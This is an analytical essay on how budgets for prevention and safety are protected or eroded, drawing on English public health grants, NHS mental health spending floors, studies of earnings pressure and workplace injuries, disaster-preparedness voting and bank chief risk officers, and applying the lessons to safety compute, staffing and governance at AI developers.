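In 2026/27 the grant rose to £4.404 billion, an apparent increase of about 14%. The King's Fund's *Measuring a moving target* explains that most of the rise was money the government had previously paid to councils separately, mainly for smoking, drug and alcohol services. Even with this money, the grant will remain below its 2016/17 value after inflation. Councils can plan further ahead because ministers have given them figures for three years, but only the first year's figures are final.

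### How protected money leaks away

A ring fence can also fail when the protected grant grows. Suppose a council has £90 million of its own and spends a tenth of it, £9 million, on prevention. The government then gives it a £5 million grant for prevention only. The council still wants to spend a tenth of its money on prevention, which is now £9.5 million, so it spends the whole grant there and cuts its own contribution to £4.5 million. It has obeyed the rule, but prevention has gained only £0.5 million and other services have gained £4.5 million.

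OpenAI's widened promise raised the same fungibility problem. The table shows, in millions of pounds, how the amount diverted to other uses depends on the size of the grant and whether the council has to maintain its own spending.

| | Own money for prevention | Grant | Total for prevention | Other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 9 | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| £5m grant, ring fence only | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 85.5 |
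| £5m grant, own spending must not fall | 9 | 5 | 14 | 81 |
| £12m grant, ring fence only | 0 | 12 | 12 | 90 |

The ring fence alone makes a difference only in the last row, where the grant exceeds the £10.2 million the council would have chosen to spend on prevention, so the council can't undo all of the increase. Even then, most of the grant ends up paying for other things. Requiring the council to maintain its own spending is much more effective, but someone has to record what the council spent before the grant and what it would count as prevention.

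Councils in England that received extra money for stop-smoking services had to maintain their own spending on them at its 2022/23 level. The Health Foundation pointed out that this arrangement could still free money for other public health work, presumably where a council had been spending more than that. According to slides by DHSC (2026), the ring fence of about £153 million for 2026/27 includes £64 million that councils were already spending on these services from the main grant. Putting this spending inside the ring fence makes it harder to withdraw. None of the £153 million is new money, since the rest replaces earlier smoking grants and programmes.

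A spending floor guards better against this substitution because it covers the total, whatever the source of the money. But an organisation can reach the total by changing what it counts. The ICB that has to raise its spending from £200 million to £208 million could do so without treating any more patients, by reclassifying as mental health care £8 million of community nursing that arguably helps people with depression.

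NHS England therefore requires the same definition in both years. If the nursing also cost £8 million last year, last year's total becomes £208 million and the new target, with 4% growth, is about £216 million, so the ICB gains nothing by relabelling. The rule works only if somebody notices the change, which was one of the accountants' tasks. Now that the separate review has gone, noticing it depends more on the people who benefit from a generous definition.

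### An American fund and the evidence from other countries

The US Congress tried to protect spending on prevention by law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Prevention and Public Health Fund and wrote its yearly amounts into the statute, eventually rising to $2 billion a year, so that its supporters would not have to win the money again in each annual budget. But in 2012 Congress removed $6.25 billion from the fund's future spending to help pay for postponing a cut in doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. In 2016 it took another $3.5 billion to help pay for a law on medical research and drug approval.

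A statute is harder to change than planning guidance, but the legislature can still amend it. Money promised for later years is also easy to cut, because no clinic has yet hired staff with it.

*Earmarking for Health* (Cashin, Sparkes and Bloom, 2017), written for the World Health Organization, reviewed many countries' experience with earmarking, or reserving revenue for a particular purpose. It found that earmarking rarely raised health's priority in the budget substantially for long, because governments often cut other health funding to compensate. Earmarks with broad purposes and a flexible link between revenue and spending tended to work better than rigid ones. This kind of evidence can't establish how much each government would have spent without its earmark, but it is consistent with the council example and the history of the American fund.

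### The case against protecting a budget

Protecting some services leaves less money for the others. If a £1 billion budget stays flat and protected services costing £400 million must grow by 3%, the other services lose £12 million, or 2% of their money. If the protected services cost £800 million, the same rule takes £24 million from the remaining £200 million, a cut of 12%. As more services gain protection, those still without it need it more.

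Something similar happened in English councils without a formal spending floor. The King's Fund cites analysis by the Institute for Government, a think tank, showing that only adult social care and children's services had seen council spending grow after inflation since 2010/11. Councils had to respond to urgent needs in both. Within children's services, preventive spending fell from £4.2 billion in 2009/10 to less than £900 million in 2023/24. A duty to help people in crisis can therefore take money away from work that might prevent crises.

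A floor can also preserve a bad use of money. The mental health standard counts what an ICB spends on hospital placements far from a patient's home, and the government wants ICBs to reduce the inappropriate ones. If an ICB replaces £10 million of distant placements with better local care costing £7 million, its qualifying spending falls by £3 million. It must then spend that £3 million on something else in mental health, even if another service needs it more. Campaigners may think this is the purpose of the standard, since it keeps the savings in mental health, but the result is poor if the ICB can't find a good use for the money in time.

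In its 2026 statement, the government said it wanted to move from input requirements to the outcomes that matter to patients. This is a reasonable aim, but mental health outcomes are harder to measure than spending and may take years to appear. If an ICB cuts a mental health service this year, it has to spend the money elsewhere in mental health to meet a spending target, but it may not miss an outcome target until after the managers responsible have left. Keeping the spending floor while better outcome measures develop seems wiser than weakening it first.

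### If the resource were chips or researchers

An AI developer could ring-fence compute by reserving 500 chips that only safety researchers may use. This would stop a product team from borrowing them in the week before a launch, when evaluators probably need them most. Executives could still cut the reserve to 300 chips the next quarter without breaking the rule. Product teams that had been running their own safety tests on another 200 chips could also stop and leave the tests to the reserved ones. To prevent this, the developer would need to record that earlier use and require the product teams to continue it.

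A spending floor would require safety compute to grow at least as fast as the developer's total compute. The choice of growth rate matters far more for an AI developer than for the NHS. A rule that protected only last year's quantity of safety compute would have the same weakness as OpenAI's promise. If the developer's total compute tripled in a year, safety's share would fall by two-thirds, whereas mental health's share in the English NHS fell from 9.0% to 8.4% over three years.

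A floor would also need the written definition and outside check that OpenAI's promise lacked, and the developer would have to apply the same definition to this year and last. A team that halved the computing its tests needed would have to find another use for the chips, just as an ICB has to find another use for money it saves on distant placements. This is less of a drawback in safety research, since evaluators could run more tests or examine the results more closely.

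Staff are harder to protect because people can stay on a safety team while doing other work. A ring fence could forbid managers from turning vacant safety posts into product posts, but it should also cover how staff spend their time, since it would achieve little if safety engineers spent four days a week helping with a launch. Setting a minimum number of safety staff would tempt managers to give product engineers new job titles or replace experienced researchers with beginners. Directors could spot the loss of experienced researchers if they saw pay and experience alongside headcount. The growth rate for staff should also be lower than for compute, because a company can triple its chips in a year but can't train three times as many good researchers in that time.

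The NHS practice of adding a shortfall to the next year's target would suit both computing time and staffing. The company would still owe a safety team any chip-hours it had failed to provide, and an unfilled post would stay open instead of disappearing from the budget. Executives would still be tempted to lower the target when chips or engineers ran short, as ministers did with the mental health standard, so any change to the target should need the board's consent.

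## Safety spending under earnings pressure and in public budgets

How tempted leaders are to cut protected spending depends on what they would lose by cutting it. Researchers have studied this in companies that have to meet profit forecasts and in governments that have to win elections. None of the studies covers AI; they look at workplace injuries and natural disasters, which are far easier to count than the harm an AI model might do.

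### What finance chiefs would cut

Analysts forecast what a listed company will earn per share each quarter, and missing the forecast by even a cent can sharply lower the share price. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed by a cent for the last quarter of 2004, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). The resulting pressure on managers to meet forecasts is called earnings pressure.

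Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance chiefs what their companies might do if, near the end of a quarter, they looked likely to miss an earnings target. About 80% agreed that they might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% agreed that they might delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. At technology companies, 90% of finance chiefs agreed that they might cut such spending.

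The researchers also described a project that would return 16% to a company whose cost of capital was 12%, but would take ten cents off this quarter's earnings per share. On average, respondents gave the company an 80% chance of going ahead if earnings would still exactly meet the forecast, and a 59% chance if they would fall ten cents short.

Only about a tenth of the executives approached for the survey gave usable responses, 401 in all. They reported what they would do rather than what their companies had done, and they were not asked about safety. Still, executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to damage their own companies, so the true figures could well be higher. Safety research also resembles the spending they said they would cut, in that it costs money now and brings benefits later.

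### Injuries when money or time is short

If managers act on these intentions, workers should get hurt more often at companies under earnings pressure. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested this with US workplace injury records. They treated a company as under pressure if it met the analysts' forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because managers may have strained to reach a result that close.

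Caskey and Ozel studied 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, using more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees at companies under earnings pressure, compared with 3.69 at the others. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher under pressure.

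The extra injuries seem to have come partly from faster or longer work and partly from spending cuts. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used general discretionary spending as a stand-in. Their measure of pressure is also crude, because some companies beat the forecast by a cent through luck, while others try hard to meet it, fail and are counted in the comparison group. These errors probably make the effect look smaller than it is. A more serious objection is that companies that often just meet forecasts may be badly run in other ways that also hurt workers.

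Caskey and Ozel partly answer this objection by comparing the companies under pressure with one another. The link between this pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments may refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. Bad management alone would not obviously produce this pattern, which suggests that managers look after safety better when someone outside their chain of command can make injuries expensive.

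A company can also neglect safety because it is short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records from 25,380 US workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debts rose by about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. But indebted companies may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also looked for events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

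- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Lenders became very cautious from August 2007, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due in the next year.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 before falling again. This changed the cash available to oil companies' other businesses.

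Cohn and Wardlaw matched the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. In all three cases, injuries fell when the parent company had more cash and rose when it had less. Scaling up from smaller changes, they estimated that extra cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. By a rough calculation, injuries fell by 2.4% after the tax change and rose by 2.8% in the credit crisis, relative to the matched workplaces.

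Each comparison has weaknesses. The workplaces in the credit crisis differed noticeably from those the researchers matched them with, and the oil group had only 19 companies. But the findings are more convincing together than separately, because a rival explanation would have to fit three unrelated events.

Cohn and Wardlaw thought safety was especially easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are rare. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

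Saving money this way may not benefit shareholders. In the same study, companies with higher injury rates were worth less the following year, although poor management could explain both. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, took the opposite approach. Its chief executive, Paul O'Neill, made safety his main priority and set a goal of no injuries at any of its 342 sites. Six years later, earnings per share had risen by more than 600%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review (2024). One success can't prove that safety caused the profits. Alcoa was also a favourable case, because preventing injuries required tighter control of manufacturing, which also improved quality and reduced costs. At an AI developer, safety work is likely to raise profits this way only if it also improves the product.

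More money doesn't always make a workplace safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased substantially when metal prices rose. A mine loses more by stopping work for a repair when its metal is worth more. Events that gave mines more cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries.

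An AI developer with plenty of money but too few chips resembles a mine during a price boom. Growing demand brings in revenue that could pay for safety work, but it also makes each chip more valuable for serving customers. If chips are scarcer than money, safety researchers could lose compute even as the company's revenue grows.

Workers' safety improved during the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies, according to a 2020 study mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review. The buyers hoped to sell the companies later and had good reason to keep their safety records clean. But in Graham and colleagues' survey, 86% of finance chiefs at private companies also said they might cut discretionary spending to meet a target, although only 46 private companies took part. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety deteriorated when lenders gained influence because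 a company had broken the terms of a loan. Pressure for quick savings can therefore come from any investor who wants results soon, and a stock listing like Anthropic's is only one way for a developer to acquire such investors.

### What voters reward

Elected governments don't have to meet profit forecasts, but they do have to persuade voters, who may not notice prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how American voters responded to federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Relief mostly compensates people after a disaster, for example farmers who have lost their crops. Preparedness pays for work such as flood protection and earthquake planning.

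Healy and Malhotra compared the vote for the president's party in nearly every US county, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote. More relief spending increased the party's vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when they left out each election in turn.

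Yet preparedness spending seemed well worth the money. Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its earlier preparedness spending and estimated that $1 prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total. These are averages, so the next dollar might prevent less, and other differences between the counties might explain part of the result. The estimate could also be too low, because it includes damage to property and crops but not deaths.

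Government spending matched the voting pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent five cents, even counting grants to fire departments meant mainly for terrorism. Officials at the federal disaster agency told the researchers that the shift happened partly because criticism after an earthquake and a hurricane had focused on failures to help the victims.

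Healy and Malhotra called the voters myopic, but they also considered other explanations. A relief payment goes to a particular household, while everyone in the area shares a flood wall. Relief also makes the news, and the government in office gets credit for it. A flood wall might prove useful only after that government has left, and even then nobody can observe how bad the flood would have been without it. For these reasons, even voters who cared a great deal about the future could fail to reward prevention. If these reasons are the main problem, better information might help, but voters who simply discount the future would probably ignore it.

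Voters could also reward prevention indirectly. In *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, Healy and Malhotra (2010) found that people voted against the president's party after economic damage from tornadoes. A government that prevented damage during its own term should therefore lose fewer votes. But Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters responded much more strongly to what presidents and governors did about severe weather than to the damage itself. A government can probably win back much of its lost support by responding well, which weakens its reason to prepare.

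### When the harm is larger than the company

A company may also neglect prevention because others would bear most of the harm. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an AI developer could spend $100 million on safety work that lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The work is worth $500 million to society (1% of $50 billion), five times its cost. But the developer's owners have only $5 billion to lose. If the accident happens, the company goes bankrupt and the victims never receive the other $45 billion. The work is therefore worth only $50 million to the owners (1% of $5 billion), half its cost, so they decline to fund it.

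The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court might order. The owners in the example know exactly how dangerous the model is, but even with no forecast to meet next quarter, they would pay for the safety work only if they had at least $10 billion to lose.

A government that answers to everyone affected doesn't have this problem, but it may consider only the years before the next election. In this example, the accident could happen at any time in the next ten years, and the safety work reduces the risk equally in each year. The table also includes people who count only the years they expect to be in charge.

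| Who decides | Largest loss they count | Years they count | What the safety work is worth to them | Do they spend $100m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for society | $50bn | 10 | $500m | Yes |
| Owners of a $5bn company | $5bn | 10 | $50m | No |
| Its chief executive, who will leave in three years | $5bn | 3 | $15m | No |
| Owners of an $80bn company | $50bn | 10 | $500m | Yes |
| A minister facing an election in two years | $50bn | 2 | $100m | Undecided |

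The minister's figure is generous because it assumes that voters would blame the government for all of the harm and give it full credit for prevention.

The judgment-proof problem also affects which dangers a company works on. The owners of the $5 billion company would spend $100 million to cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by ten percentage points, because that would reduce their expected losses by $200 million. They would turn down the work on the larger accident, although that work is worth more than twice as much to society. Such a company could have an excellent record on ordinary failures and still do very little about catastrophes. Owners of a larger company have more to lose, but the damage from the catastrophes that evaluation teams look for could exceed what any company is worth.

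The calculation assumes that a court would make the developer pay everything it could. If the victims had only a 50% chance of winning and the owners would otherwise lose nothing, the owners would need $20 billion at stake before they paid for the work. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the owners' losses, but they couldn't lose more than the company is worth.

Compulsory insurance could reduce the problem. An insurer covering the full $50 billion would expect to save $500 million from the safety work, and if it took even a quarter of that off the premium, the developer would save $125 million by doing the work. But the insurer would need to be able to tell good safety work from bad, and to pay $50 billion if the accident happened. A regulator could instead require the work, but it would also need to know which work was worth requiring.

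### How firms and public budgets differ

The pressures on firms and governments overlap, but they differ enough that a rule which works in one may fail in the other.

| | Firms | Public budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Owners, up to what the company is worth; workers, customers and strangers bear the rest | Citizens, who also vote and pay taxes |
| Who sees prevention | Mostly staff and some directors | Officials, auditors and campaigners, but few voters |
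| Time horizon | The next quarter, fundraising round or launch | The next budget or election |
| Competition | Rivals can win customers within months | Other parties can promise lower taxes or more popular spending |
| What limits the budget | Revenue, investors' patience and, for AI developers, chips and skilled staff | Taxes, borrowing and the needs of other services |
| Who can bind successors | Owners through the company's constitution, or anyone with an enforceable contract | Legislators, until a later legislature changes the law |

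An important advantage of public budgets is that outsiders can see the spending. Campaigners knew that mental health's share of English NHS spending was falling because ministers published the figures. A developer can usually keep its safety spending private, so its employees may be the only people who notice a cut. A firm's spending floor also has to withstand pressure from competitors, not just colleagues. If one developer spends more on safety and its rivals don't, it may lose customers to them, whereas a health authority that funds mental health doesn't lose patients to the authority next door. The floor would be easier to keep if it applied to all developers.

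Leaders in both companies and governments find it hard to bind their successors. A new chief executive can reverse most internal rules without asking anyone outside the company, unless the rule is in a contract or the company's constitution. Legislators generally have to change a law in public, which gives opponents time to organise, but they still cut the American prevention fund.

Firms have some advantages too. Executives can move chips quickly, while a public body may have to wait for next year's budget. Speed is valuable when a new model turns out to be more dangerous than its developers expected.

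Customers will also pay for reliability. A bank that uses an AI model to handle payments cares whether the model makes mistakes or leaks information, and it can choose another supplier. This gives the developer a commercial reason to fund a good deal of testing. But the bank is paying to avoid its own losses, and it has much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon. The judgment-proof problem is worst for harms of this kind.

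Large customers can also ask suppliers to protect other people. Government purchasing gave American manufacturers a reason to prevent injuries to their workers, and a government buying AI could similarly ask for evidence that the developer had tested for dangers to the public. This requirement would work best if the developer depended heavily on government business and officials were willing to buy elsewhere.

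Finally, a firm has to attract staff. Workers in dangerous jobs tend to demand higher pay, and Cohn and Wardlaw cite estimates that the extra pay is equivalent to between $50,000 and $300,000 for each additional injury a company should expect. Most AI researchers are not in physical danger from their work, but many care about what a model could do to other people. If good researchers refuse offers from a developer with a poor safety record, or leave it for a rival, executives will feel the loss much sooner than the effects of a rare accident. This depends on researchers knowing the developer's record and having somewhere better to go. The deterrent is also weaker if mainly safety researchers leave, since executives under pressure to launch may not hurry to replace them.

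## Chief risk officers in banks

Banks face earnings pressure like other listed companies, and make much of their money by taking risks. Many employ a chief risk officer, a senior executive who tracks risks across the whole bank and challenges the people who take them. The job resembles running a safety function at an AI developer, since both involve objecting to profitable work because of a harm that may never happen. Researchers have compared dozens of banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–08, so there is much better evidence about risk officers than about heads of AI safety.

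### The three lines model

Banks usually organise their checks on risk according to the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes its parts:

- The first line consists of the business units, such as trading desks, which serve customers and manage the risks of doing so.
- The second line consists of specialists who help the business units manage risk, monitor them and challenge them. In a bank, the chief risk officer leads this work.
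- The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

Suppose a trading desk wants to lend $500 million to an investment fund. The desk examines the fund's finances. The risk function limits the bank's exposure to $300 million and monitors whether the desk stays within that limit. Months later, internal auditors check whether the figures were right and whether anyone acted when the desk exceeded the limit.

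The first two lines are both part of management, so a chief executive may have power over both the desk and the person checking it. Only internal audit is independent of management by design.

The model became popular after the financial crisis, when regulators began recommending it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institution had adopted it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. Research on chief risk officers is more informative but covers only part of the model.

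### Why a profitable desk is hard to stop

Suppose a trading desk earns $20 million in a normal year but has a 2% chance each year of losing $2 billion. On average, it costs the bank about $20 million a year, but it has about a 90% chance of going five years without that loss. A risk officer who wants to close the desk will probably look wrong for years, while the traders collect bonuses.

Who the chief risk officer reports to affects who wins this argument. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profits has a reason to side with the desk, and a risk officer who answers only to that chief executive may lose their job for persisting. A risk officer who answers to the board can appeal to the directors, although they may also want the profits.

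Pay matters partly because a risk officer whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits would lose money by closing the desk. Pay also signals rank, and a trader who earns ten times as much as the risk officer may not take the officer's objections seriously. Direct access to the board matters because a chief executive who summarises the risk officer's reports for the directors can leave out the worst findings.

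Risk officers have differed over how to gain influence. According to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, some wanted to be an expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. An adviser has to persuade people, as ethics workers at technology companies did. Building risk into performance measures changes what the desk gets credit for. In the example, a bank could charge the desk $40 million a year for its expected losses, turning its $20 million profit into a $20 million loss. This is a good answer to the incentive problem, but it works only if somebody can estimate the 2% reasonably well.

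### How banks with strong risk functions fared

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with more powerful risk functions took less risk. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They collected six facts about each company's risk function from its annual filings.

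| What the index records | Average, 1995–2010 |
|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% of company-years |
| The officer has executive rank | 40% |
| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% of company-years |
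| The committee meets more often than the average for all the companies | 44% |

Companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives. When the risk officer was not one of them, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth. This probably overstated many officers' power, which would make any benefit of a strong risk function harder to find.

The researchers combined the six facts into a single score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights to capture as much of the variation between companies as possible. This prevents researchers from picking weights to suit their theory, but the weights reflect how the six facts vary together, so they don't show which matters most for safety.

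The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. This fall averaged 4.7%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Over the whole period, the same difference in score went with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would mean an average fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%, a useful but modest improvement.

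In normal years, companies with strong risk functions had no better share returns than the others. This helps to explain why a bank might neglect its risk function, since a chief executive watching the share price would have seen little reward for a powerful risk officer until the crisis came.

None of the six facts in the index covers whom the chief risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined this at 85 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. The banks' shares lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for differences such as size and capital, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the other banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower.

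These differences are very large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could therefore change the result considerably. Share returns are also an indirect measure of how well a bank controlled its risks.

In a larger group of 372 banks, having the risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Having a risk committee did not help by itself either, but banks whose committees met more often had better returns. The researchers estimated that a bank whose committee met four times a year did worse than a similar bank with no committee, while one whose committee met eight times did better. Board expertise also helped less than the hospital studies would suggest. Banks with more directors from finance did no better in the crisis,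 and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspected that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time.

### Did the risk officers make the difference?

As with attentive hospital boards, a powerful risk officer may simply be a sign of a cautious bank. But a bank planning to take large risks may strengthen its risk function first, which would hide some of that function's benefit.

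Ellul and Yerramilli used the 1998 Russian financial crisis to test whether banks build strong risk functions because they need them. If so, the banks with the worst losses in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions the most afterwards. Those banks did not, and their risk functions were still weaker than other banks' in later years. This suggests that lasting differences in culture affected both the risks banks took and their checks on those risks, which is a serious problem for simple comparisons of banks.

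The researchers therefore also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. Tail risk was still lower in the year after a company's index score rose. But a company might become more cautious after a bad year, and then both reduce its risks and strengthen its risk function. To address this, the researchers needed something that changed a company's risk function without directly changing its appetite for risk. They used the average improvement in risk functions between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size, and the link with lower tail risk remained.

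This method is clever but imperfect, because companies of similar size may have faced similar changes in law and business in those years, which could have affected their later risks in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that both explanations were important and very hard to separate. When they split the index into its components, neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight had a detectable link with tail risk within the same company over time. The evidence supports a strong risk function as a whole better than it supports any one component, such as a pay rise for the officer.

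Aebi and colleagues used each bank's reporting lines as they stood in 2006, so the crisis could not have caused them. But they found no suitable way to rule out that some other difference between the banks explained both the reporting lines and the returns.

### What US law required after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better opportunity because it forced some banks to change. Under the rules that followed, listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. The larger companies had until January 2015 to comply, and the others had until that July. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a risk committee to $50 billion.

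The chief risk officer has to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* The rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 252.33* requires a risk committee that has no other function, reports to the full board and receives reports from the chief risk officer at least every quarter. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidelines for large national banks in 2014. It expected directors to challenge managers credibly, and banks to plan for orderly succession and avoid pay that encouraged imprudent risks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Simpson Thacher Discusses OCC Guidelines for Bank Risk Guidance* (2014).

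*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 companies that had to create a risk committee with 38 large companies that already had one. Share prices became less volatile in both groups after the law passed, but the drop was no larger in the group that had to create committees. The paper also compared companies just above the $10 billion threshold with companies just below it, which should have been similar except for the new rule. The committees made no detectable difference there either. The version published later, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reached the same conclusion.

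The evidence on chief risk officers is much weaker, because only four companies had to appoint one. Their risk seemed to rise compared with that of 19 companies that already had one. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, so it may have arisen because the financial crisis affected the two groups differently.

Some of these companies may have complied without giving the committee or officer any real power. This could reconcile the study with Ellul and Yerramilli's, which measured how strong a risk function was rather than whether it existed. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it by requiring randomly chosen banks to give their risk officers real power.

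A risk function may also have an aim other than reducing risk. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) likewise found that setting up a committee did not make banks less risky on average, but argued that one can still be valuable. A bank that understands its risks better may sensibly take more of some and less of others.

Chief risk officers may even do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) suggest in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that these officers encouraged banks to use new and untested derivatives, complex contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. The officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped banks get close to the limit of the risk they could take. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell added that other managers may have become less careful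 once the bank had a risk officer. Product teams at an AI developer could also become less careful if they assumed the safety team was handling the dangers.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although US rules required one even at much smaller banks. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose that year. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

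The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that the bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. Managers also changed the assumptions in a risk model so that the measured risk fell, without properly dealing with the risk itself. The vacancy can't explain problems that began five years earlier. It is better evidence that the bank placed little value on the job, and it left the bank with no senior person whose main duty was to object as interest rates rose.

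A vacancy in the chief risk officer's post doesn't always end badly. Before the 2008 crisis, American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reported that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive was acting as its chief risk officer until the bank found a new one. This made him responsible for checking his own decisions, but JPMorgan survived the crisis.

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, had a chief risk officer throughout the events that led to its losses on Archegos, a firm that invested one man's fortune. Archegos had made very large bets on a few companies' shares with the help of several banks. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay what it owed. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than 340 times the roughly $16 million in revenue it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

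A 2021 report that Credit Suisse commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss found that the business had focused on short-term profit, and that both its managers and the risk function had failed to act on large and persistent breaches of the bank's limits. The risk function therefore had the numbers it needed but did not make the business reduce its exposure.

Critics had noticed similar weaknesses in the three lines model well before this. Schuett cites research that second-line staff often lack the independence or expertise to challenge the business, and sometimes don't realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Another complaint is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". When a limit is breached, for example, the desk may assume that the risk function would object if the breach were serious, while the risk function assumes that the desk is already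 dealing with it. A bank could prevent this by naming one person who must reduce the exposure by a set date, and telling the board if that person doesn't.

### Copying the model in an AI developer

Schuett found no sign in 2022 that large technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the three lines model, although the large companies had internal auditors. He proposed that they adopt it. The managers of each AI product, or the lead researchers on each project, would be the first people responsible for its risks, and executives such as the chief technology officer would have final responsibility. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett thought the model could reveal risks that nobody was responsible for and help directors oversee management.

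In later work, he argued that developers of the most advanced models particularly need internal audit. Auditors could tell the board which safety practices were failing and take reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that internal audit slows a company down and that senior managers can gain control of it.

To apply the three lines model, a developer would have to decide which line its safety staff belong in. Alignment researchers who help train an AI model are part of the first line, even though they work on safety, so someone else should check their claims about it. Evaluators could be in the second line if they had the standing to challenge the product team. Internal auditors could check that the evaluators ran the tests they reported and that safety researchers received the compute they were promised. They could report the results to a board committee such as OpenAI's safety committee.

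Data on past losses gives a bank's risk officer a large advantage over an AI developer's. Suppose a bank's model predicts that trading losses will exceed $10 million on one day in a hundred, or two or three trading days a year. If losses exceed that amount on twelve days in a year, the officer can show that the model is wrong. An AI developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year can't test its estimate this way, because it would probably see none in ten years whether the true chance was 0.1% or 5%. Banks have the same difficulty with their rarest losses, but they have far more ordinary losses to learn from. A developer could record less serious failures and near misses, though these may be a poor guide to the worst failures.

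It is also less clear that a strong risk function would pay for itself at an AI developer. Banks with strong risk functions were more profitable in the crisis, so their owners had a reason to want them, even if they recognized it late. An AI developer can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes (the judgment-proof problem). A risk officer whose job was to protect the developer's value could therefore do it very well and still accept too much danger to the public. The developer would have to make limiting harm to outsiders part of the officer's duties.

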